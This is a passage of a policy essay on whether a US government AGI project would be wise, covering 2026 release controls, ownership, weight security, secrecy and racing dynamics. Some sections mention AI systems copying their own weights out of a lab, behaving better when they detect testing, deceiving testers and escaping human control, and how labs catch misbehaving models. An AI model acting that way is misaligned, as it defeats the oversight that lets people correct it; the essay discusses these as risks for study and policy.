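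OpenAI followed on June 26, confirming that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as the best route to a wider release but didn't want it to become the long-term default. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) concludes from this that the government was setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

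Critics with quite different politics concluded that the framework, which the administration reportedly finished in August but didn't publish, is not voluntary in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary in name only. A writer at the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation says in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that he had predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, also describes the result as licensing in practice.

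"Licensing" may not be the right word for this, since a company that applies for a license can usually read the requirements and appeal a refusal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a looser series of interventions in individual companies, without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of a licensing system, because officials act arbitrarily and after the fact. It adds that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

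Just Security's legal argument still has some force. Export controls gave the government a way to restrict a model that foreigners could use, but they are an odd basis for deciding what Americans may use at home. If a company refused to cooperate and sued, the government might lose. So far the leading labs have mostly complied, perhaps because complying delays them by only a few weeks and a lawsuit would take much longer.

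On the range from subsidy to nationalization, officials have gone as far as directing labs, but only over the release of models. They have influenced when two labs could sell their models and to whom. They haven't told either lab what to train, how to use its chips or whom to hire, the decisions that would determine how soon anyone reaches AGI.

These controls could even hinder a US effort to reach AGI first. RANE warns that limits on releases and exports threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. American companies do risk losing sales, since a foreign customer who loses access to a model without warning may not come back. The effect on research is less clear, because a lab that has to delay a release can still use the model internally, including to build the next one, though with less revenue to pay for it.

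### Ownership

In June 2026, people in Washington discussed having the federal government take shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent stake. There is no public sign that the government had acquired shares in OpenAI or Anthropic by December.

In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants the government had already promised into shares. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gives taxpayers a share of any profits but gives officials very little control over the company.

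Buying half of a frontier lab would be a much bigger step. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so half of it would have cost $250 billion, or about 50 times the Genesis funding. The government could pay less if Congress forced the company to issue new shares, but shareholders would sue.

Even then, half the shares might not give the government control. In 2025, a nonprofit foundation appointed OpenAI's board, and a special trust could elect most of Anthropic's. The government would need to change those arrangements, or get special voting rights, before it could decide what the companies built. It would also own shares in the companies rather than the model weights.

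Genesis also raises questions of ownership, because the government owns the national laboratories and much of their data, while private partners supply chips, cloud computing and models. The November 2025 order requires the Energy Department to write policies on who will own discoveries made with the platform, including those from AI-directed experiments. These policies matter a good deal to a company that helps find a new drug. They don't give the government ownership of AGI, because AI companies are developing their frontier models outside Genesis.

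### How near policy is to the 2024 proposal

| Feature | What the Commission wanted | What exists in December 2026 | How near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | Race to AGI and acquire it | Science goals in many fields, and a general wish to lead in AI | Far |
| Money | Long contracts with leading AI and cloud companies | More than $5 billion for Genesis, plus ordinary contracts | Far |
| Priority | A DX rating for AI | Help with land and permits, no known rating | Far, but quick to change |
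| Central command | Left to the executive branch | A senior task force with no stated powers or budget | Partway |
| Control over private models | Not mentioned | Repeated intervention in releases, on uncertain legal grounds | Beyond the proposal |
| Ownership | Unclear, since "acquiring" could mean several things | Talk of equity stakes | Far, if it meant owning AGI |

The Commission wanted the government to help companies go faster, but the government's most forceful actions have made two of them delay releases. Supporters of a project can fairly answer that any serious program would include some control over releases, and that officials are learning how to deal with the labs. Still, it would be hard to turn that control into a crash program. The secretary of defense could issue a DX rating quickly, and Trump could give the Force more control over the agencies with another order. Congress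 would have to approve spending on a wartime scale, and it has had the Commission's proposal for two years without funding it.

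## Would secrecy make the project safer?

Secrecy would probably make a national AGI project safer if it protected the model weights, but more dangerous if it covered the evidence on whether the AI was under control. A project could in principle guard the weights without classifying that evidence, but the government's record in the 1940s and in 2026 suggests that it would classify too much.

### The case for locking up the weights

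Anyone who copied the weights of the project's best model would catch up with the project that day. If the model was good enough to do AI research, it could also help them build the next one, so the project might struggle to regain its lead.

Theft would also undo decisions made for safety. Suppose the project held back a model because it gave good advice on making viruses. Whoever stole the weights could ignore that decision and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a related danger, in which an AI system copies its own weights to outside computers and spreads from there. A strict limit on how much data can leave the building helps against both theft and self-copying.

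The standard study of securing model weights is a 2024 report by RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a lab's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND defines five security levels, each based on which attackers a lab at that level could plausibly stop.

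| Level | Attackers it should stop | What those attackers have, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
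| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged that no lab could reach SL5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A company can hire good engineers and secure its buildings, but it can't run its own counterintelligence service, and it doesn't know what American intelligence agencies know about Chinese hacking methods.

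Labs don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs had nearly finished SL2 and were moving toward SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some of SL4. This is one specialist's estimate, but it fits Harris and Harris's view that China has already penetrated the labs. By RAND's figures, SL5 should stop attackers with a thousand times the budget of those SL3 should stop. The 2026 paper *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only the first revision of a standard for SL5, the top level, so labs are still working out what they would have to build. Their security teams are also trying not to slow down development, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

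One real advantage of a government project might be that its model weights would be harder to steal. A lab with millions of customers has to send out so much data that a thief could hide stolen weights in the traffic. A research site with no customers could limit outgoing data to, say, 100 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a two-terabyte model would take more than seven months to leak out.

Still, the government loses secrets too. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for security clearances. The next year a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), and North Korea used one of them in the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals. Even without a takeover, private labs could get the help that RAND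 thinks they need, much as companies that build fighter jets already follow government security rules.

### What compartments did in the 1940s

The weights are a file, so a project can guard them while its staff talk freely to one another. Training methods are harder to protect because people carry them in their heads. Gan's model suggests that keeping rivals from copying the project's discoveries would matter a great deal, but to do that the project would have to control what its researchers told each other.

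Groves kept the Manhattan Project secret through compartmentalization: people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. The danger became clear at Oak Ridge, when the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution with little care. The officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and assumed that smaller amounts were harmless. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, or that slow neutrons can start a chain reaction in far less uranium. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby, though there would have been no atomic explosion.

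The people who understood the danger worked at a different site from those creating it, so Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman, then in his twenties, to explain the problem. By his later account, the Army didn't want the plant's staff to know how the material behaved, and gave way only when he said that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

Something similar could easily happen in an AGI project. One team might notice that a model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Another might see unexplained traffic on the network at night. Either observation alone could look like a minor bug, but someone who knew about both might have reason to shut the system down.

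Scientists resisted the compartments from the start. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned after about six weeks in 1943, partly over security rules that he found morbidly depressing. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project by drafting Einstein's letter, complained for years that compartments were delaying the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got Groves to accept a weekly colloquium where scientists from different groups could discuss each other's problems. This made discussion within Los Alamos fairly open, though the laboratory remained tightly closed to outsiders.

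Feynman also described a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months. Feynman may have embellished the story, and the group had also improved its methods, but part of his point was that the soldiers invented many of the improvements once they understood the purpose.

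### The spy in the colloquium

Wartime secrecy worked reasonably well against Germany and Japan but failed against the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States for the next forty years. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, joined the British bomb program in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a courier in Santa Fe a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, and Fuchs confessed the following January.

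Theodore Hall, a physicist who was still a teenager when he arrived, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on secrets from Los Alamos, even though the site was isolated and fenced and the Army read the mail. The three men seem to have known nothing of each other's spying.

People usually cite Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, to show that secrecy doesn't work. But Groves could have concluded that the project needed stricter compartments, which would have left Fuchs with less to give away. Both readings have some truth. The openness that helped scientists catch mistakes also helped Fuchs, and an AGI project would face the same choice between openness and secrecy with more at stake. Soviet engineers still needed four years, a lot of uranium and many factories after Fuchs gave them what he knew, whereas stolen model weights would save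 a rival far more time.

The reasonable compromise is to give very few people direct access to the weights and let researchers discuss almost everything else. Most alignment researchers can study a model through a controlled connection, without a copy of it. This would have done little to stop Fuchs, who stole ideas, but it would protect the weights, which are the easiest thing to steal and the most useful to a thief. If the project accepted that some ideas would leak, its safety staff could keep talking to each other.

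### What outsiders can't check

Private labs also keep secrets, so a national project would not replace an open system. The experience of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews the labs' safety claims, gives some idea of what outsiders already miss.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller version. One section argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think that its system for catching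 models that misbehave inside the company was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So someone who read only the public version would have been too confident. This is one report from one company, and in another case the withheld material could just as well be reassuring. But an organization that chooses what to withhold will often be tempted to leave out what embarrasses it, even if it has a respectable reason for each cut.

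The same case is also the best evidence for giving reviewers access to secrets. METR saw the withheld examples and gave the public its assessment of them. It could do so because Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, did neither. In a national project, officials would hold that veto, and the race to reach AGI first could give them a reason to use it.

METR's next attempt went less smoothly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it left out. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both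 METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Letting a few hundred more people examine the evidence would help with a question that hard.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and outsiders can't fully judge that disagreement.

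Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the reviewers said that nothing redacted had been important to their conclusions, apart from a few exceptions they marked. The two exercises addressed different questions, so the difference between them isn't clear evidence of a trend. It does suggest that secrecy will be tightest around how fast AI is improving AI. A national project would probably classify that information first, since it is the most useful thing for a competitor to know, but it is also one of the most useful things for the public to know if it fears losing control.

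Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives the deeper reason for letting many people examine the evidence. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the tests. An auditor can check a bank's accounts in private because accountants agree on the rules, but alignment researchers are still debating how to measure safety, and most of them can't take part if the best evidence is secret.

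### Who could work there, and what they could say

The clearance problems that would slow a merger would also deprive the project of alignment researchers. The field is small, and some of its members would refuse a job that kept them from publishing. The wartime record on clearances isn't encouraging either. The Army refused Einstein a clearance in 1940. Groves tried to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien. Security officers objected to Oppenheimer, and Groves had to order his clearance himself. The Army accepted British assurances about Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy.

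Employees of a classified project would find it much harder to warn anyone outside it. People in the industry can now publicly call for AI development to slow down, and Cotra reports that a number of researchers and leaders did so in 2026. A lab employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit, but since January 2026 California law has protected some frontier lab employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An employee of a classified project who gave a newspaper details of such a danger could face up to ten years in prison for each offense under the Espionage Act, even if the warning was correct.

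The nuclear program shows how long secrecy can hide a danger. In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air, apparently to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People who lived downwind did not find out until 1986.

### The secret rules for testing models

The Trump administration's framework for reviewing frontier models before release is a more recent example. It applies to models built by private companies rather than by the government, but it shows what today's officials consider too sensitive to publish.

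Some of the secrecy came from the June 2026 order and its classified hacking test. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the director of the NSA decides which models the order covers. The European Union, by contrast, publishes its criteria for classifying AI risks. There is a fair argument for keeping the test secret, since labs that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and a list of the attacks that models can carry out would interest criminals.

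But the administration withheld much more than the test. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the framework's details, which left other companies, researchers and even allied governments without that information.

On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. The group argued that the executive branch was choosing which products companies could release, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government also reached an agreement with the group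 over the remaining documents, but then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what officials refused to release on October 30:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority
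- 28 messages to AI labs that named the "trusted partners" allowed to use a model before its release

Officials said that disclosing the seven-page set of rules could cause grave damage to national security, and that they couldn't separate out any part that was safe to publish. They may have good reasons to hide the partners, since a spy would want to know which organizations have early access to a powerful model. There seems to be much less reason to hide what the government asks of a company, or which law lets it ask. If officials are this cautious about a set of rules, they would probably be at least as cautious about a report on their own AI system's failures.

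### How far the usual safeguards would help

Supporters of a national project can point to several ways of overseeing secret work, some with a good record. One is to give independent experts security clearances. In 2006 JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the government, reviewed classified research on how plutonium ages in nuclear warheads. It concluded that the plutonium in most weapon types would last at least a century, and the government published a summary. AI companies have begun something similar. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its employees do.

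Cleared reviewers would catch many ordinary mistakes and some serious ones. They would address most of the worry about careless work, provided that the project can't choose or fire them. They are a weaker answer to Cotra's argument, because plutonium is much better understood than alignment, and twenty cleared experts might share the same wrong idea about how to test an AI system. In science outside the project, such errors get corrected because anyone with a different idea can try to prove the accepted one wrong.

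Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could receive warnings from staff. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. An AGI project run by the Energy Department might need a new law to get the same system. The process can also take three weeks, which could be a long time if an AI was already misbehaving, so the faster channel that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would suit such a warning better.

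The larger weakness is that presidents can fire inspectors general. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Congress got it after a public fight, and Trump fired the inspector general the next year. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 more in one night. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them. Staff who wanted to report a danger in a project the president cared about would know this history.

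A president can't fire members of congressional committees, but the members can't say much publicly about secret programs. Senator Ron Wyden knew for years that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could only hint at it. Congress ended the program in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked it. Committees could still cut off an AGI project's funding, but they would need their own technical staff to know when to do so.

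The most convincing reply is to guard the weights and publish the safety findings. Anthropic does this in part. It keeps its weights secret, but the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the report's argument could be wrong, for instance if models recognize tests more often than the company believes. Congress set a precedent in nuclear weapons work in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects secret weapons sites and makes public recommendations that the energy secretary has to answer. The board can't order a site to close, but it can publish a warning that contains no secrets without the site's permission.

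Some safety findings could also help rivals build better models. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A project would have to hold some findings back, but it could usually report that a model had deceived its testers, how often this happened and whether the fix worked, without explaining how to build the model.

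If the project had a rule like that, cleared reviewers, and a fairly open internal culture, the objection to compartments would be much weaker, and the shortage of cleared researchers would mostly add cost and delay. The objection about outside checking holds up best. It could justify barring a secret project from training much stronger models until researchers have better ways to test them. Protection for staff would depend on whether Congress gave an outside board, rather than the project's own leaders, the final say over which safety findings to publish. Secrecy would also make the project's leaders harder to restrain and its aims harder for a rival to verify, and publishing test results would do little to solve either problem.

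## Would racing cut safety testing short?

Racing would probably cut safety testing short, because a team that stopped to test its AI would risk losing to one that didn't. A single team with a big lead could stop to test and still finish first, as supporters of a national project argue, but the lead might be too short for the work that safety needs. The people deciding whether to stop would also have won their funding by promising to beat China, which might make them reluctant to do so.

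### An uncontrollable prize

*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) replied to the Commission's report the day after it was published and called an AGI race "a suicide race". Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He argued that a system better than people at general problem solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. Nobody has a reliable way to control such a system or give it the goals its makers intend. Teams in a race would have no chance to find one, and they would have a strong incentive to hand more decisions to the AI.

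The argument is that the United States could reach AGI first and gain neither a weapon nor a tool. The bomb's designers could assume that a working bomb would go off where the crew dropped it, but an AGI could work very well and still not do what the government wanted. In that case, the points that the winner collects in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's simple game would not correspond to any real gain.

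Tegmark overstates parts of his case. He accused the Commission of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable, but its recommendation failed to discuss control at all. He also moves from claiming that nobody can control AGI yet to claiming that it is inherently uncontrollable, which experts disagree about. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic has said making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. But the objection to racing holds if nobody can control AGI yet and there is some reason to think that a race would leave less time to learn how.

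Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how racing could cut safety testing short, using a simple picture of AI safety from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer is safe as long as the most capable AI it has built is less capable than the most capable AI it could build safely. Safety research raises that safe level, but the developer still has to measure both levels and hold back when they get close. Racing makes this harder in two ways. If a race halves the time between model generations, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a stronger one arrives. A developer that fears losing will also move people and computing power from safety to capability.

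Time lost to racing matters less while models are far from AGI, because researchers can learn more about controlling advanced AI by studying advanced models. A year spent waiting in 2020 would have been worth less for safety research than a month with the models of 2026. But for the same reason, the months just before and after AGI would be the most valuable for safety work, and a race would be most intense then.

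### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically as a contest between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

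Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher, and enmity is 0.8.

1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster.
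2. The follower can win by choosing anything below 0.3. That gives it almost a 30 percent chance of a safe success, worth nearly 0.3.
3. If the follower lets the leader win, there is a 50 percent chance of a safe outcome that it values at only 0.2, so it expects 0.1. The follower therefore cuts its precautions and takes the lead.
4. The leader has to cut its own precautions to get back in front, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety has fallen to 0.25.
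5. To win now, the follower would have to go down to 0.05, and winning would be worth 0.05. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.05 (a quarter of 0.2), so the follower has nothing to gain by going lower.

The leader wins with a 75 percent chance of disaster. For any lead *D*, the undercutting stops when the follower's two choices are worth the same:

*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = *D*/*e*

If *D*/*e* is greater than 1, the leader can be completely safe and still win. The formula is the same with more than two teams, because only the gap between the top two matters.

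| Situation | Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Double the lead | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Half the enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both changes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| Same lead, maximum enmity | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Slightly larger lead, maximum enmity | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Double the lead, maximum enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

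Both sides of the debate can use this formula. A supporter of a national project would point to *D*. The leading American lab's closest rival is often another American lab, only months behind. Merging them would remove that rival, and pooling their chips might widen the gap with China. Armstrong and colleagues say merging teams is the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. If enmity is at its maximum and the teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.6, their equations give an average risk of disaster of 90 percent with five teams and 80 percent with two, so a race between two teams would still be very dangerous.

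An opponent would argue that the project could raise enmity, *e*. A Chinese official who hears Washington announce a Manhattan Project, and hears its supporters talk about a decisive advantage, has good reason to regard an American victory as a disaster. In the table, increasing the lead by a quarter brings no benefit if enmity also rises by a quarter. Enmity can't go above 1 in the model, so from the table's starting point of 0.8, doubling the lead would reduce the risk whatever happened to enmity. But if enmity started at 0.4, a project that doubled the lead and pushed enmity to the maximum would raise the risk from 50 to 60 percent. In reality, a government might prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. The paper mentions this possibility but leaves it aside.

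### What the model leaves out

The percentages aren't forecasts. The model puts a lab's capability and its precautions on the same scale, which nobody can do in practice, and it makes many other simplifications.

- Every team knows the odds. In practice, officials could believe that the risk was 2 percent when it was 40, and race into it without any enmity.
- Precautions only slow a team down. Some safety work also produces a better product, since customers want AI that does what they ask.
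- A disaster hurts all the teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. An accident that mainly hurt the country responsible would give each team a stronger reason to be careful.
- Each team chooses its safety level once. It can't slow down after seeing a rival do so.

The last simplification matters a lot, and a newer model drops it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. A disaster would end both firms' profits forever.

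In this model, greater danger can end the race. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome and a firm that is ahead eventually pauses to let safety research catch up. At risk levels in between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simpler game, where each player is either always safe or always unsafe. With that game's numbers, unsafe play is the only stable outcome when the maximum risk of disaster is below roughly 50 percent, and safe play is the only one above about 92 percent.

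Suppose that two firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and that the risk of disaster is the same however far they get ahead of safety research. If they kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 10 percent a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's equations, the firms would do better to hold back only if racing carried a risk of disaster of more than about 10 percent a year. This threshold assumes that firms care only about their own lost profits. They would hold back at a lower risk if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

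This slightly strengthens the case for a government project, because a government is supposed to care about its citizens' lives as well as its income. But a government may also care more than a company does about beating a foreign rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A lot would depend on how dangerous they thought AGI was.

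The two models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. In their example with two teams and maximum enmity, the average risk is 80 percent if every team's capability is public and 70 percent if no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices and responds. Their result probably fits a national project better, since governments can and do react to each other. If so, a secret project would make it harder for both countries to slow down.

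In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Supporters of a race may not accept this, because slowing down can mean giving up the lead that the project was meant to secure.

### How much time testers have in 2026

Safety testers already have little time, even without a crash program, because models are improving so quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person two hours. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now have one as long as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues, horizons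 will grow about tenfold in a year.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

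Success on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work, which is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google collected on their own employees' use of AI. For the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace whole research teams. It is less reassuring about safety, because testers have to consider the most dangerous thing a model can do as well as what it usually does.

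Running a test doesn't take very long. A full evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. At the current rate, the length of tasks that the best AI models can complete would grow by only about 9 percent in two weeks.

Making new tests is a bigger problem. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added harder ones, but on the present trend, by the autumn of 2027 the best models would reach tasks that take a skilled person a full working month. To measure reliably how long such a task takes, METR would have to pay several people to spend about a month each on it. It could estimate the time instead, but the result would be less certain.

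Some dangers also take longer to appear as models improve. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, mentions models that work in large groups, have long memories or pursue a goal over a long period. A week of testing can't reveal how such a model will behave in its third month. annawang proposes a legal minimum testing period before a lab uses a new model internally, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow by more than three-quarters during a 90-day wait, which helps explain why no lab wants to wait alone.

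Companies do much of their testing before they release a model to customers, but a secret national project might never release one. Researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*) that labs have often not put safeguards in place for the models they use internally. If a national project also lacked these safeguards, it could use its most powerful model for research for months before anyone tested it properly.

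AI is also helping capabilities research more than safety testing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported. Models learn most easily from tasks with answers that a computer can check, and a good safety test is hard to check that way. Better models may close this gap, but until they do, faster AI research will tend to leave testers further behind.

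A crash program could make matters worse by increasing computing power in bigger steps from one model to the next. As of 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time the effective computing power behind its models doubled, while Anthropic's called for them after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If a project pooled the country's chips for one run 64 times as large as the last, that run would span six doublings. The project's staff could still test unfinished versions along the way, but each test might hold up a very expensive cluster while officials watched the schedule closely.

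### Could the bomb have set fire to the air?

The original Manhattan Project shows that a crash program can stop to consider a catastrophic risk. In July 1942, Oppenheimer and a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to design a bomb. Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, and the reaction could then spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who oversaw the project's physics research.

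Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions. For the fire to spread, fusion would have to produce energy faster than the hot air lost it. Bethe worked out that the air would radiate its energy away too quickly, so any burning would die out.

The physicists came back to the question several times. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. They made pessimistic assumptions wherever they lacked data and still found that energy losses would exceed the gains. But they called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. A story later spread that Compton would have accepted up to a three in a million chance of ignition. Bethe rejected the story and said ignition was impossible.

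This story is encouraging for supporters of a national project. Scientists in a secret wartime program reported the worst danger they could think of to their superiors and kept checking whether it could happen. But they had advantages that alignment researchers lack. They could use known physics to calculate an upper limit on the energy released and a lower limit on the energy lost. No comparable theory limits what an AI system more capable than its makers might do. The physicists also had a reassuring answer three years before the first test, so caution never delayed them.

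The Manhattan Project handled the danger of fallout less well. Groves wanted to test the first bomb before President Truman began talks with Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, and the Army went ahead after a night of storms. It had prepared to evacuate people living downwind, but it moved nobody, even though its monitors found high radiation near several ranches. Calculations could also go wrong once the designs became more complicated. Scientists at Los Alamos overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and in 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted. The fallout made Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill.

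### Could one project slow down?

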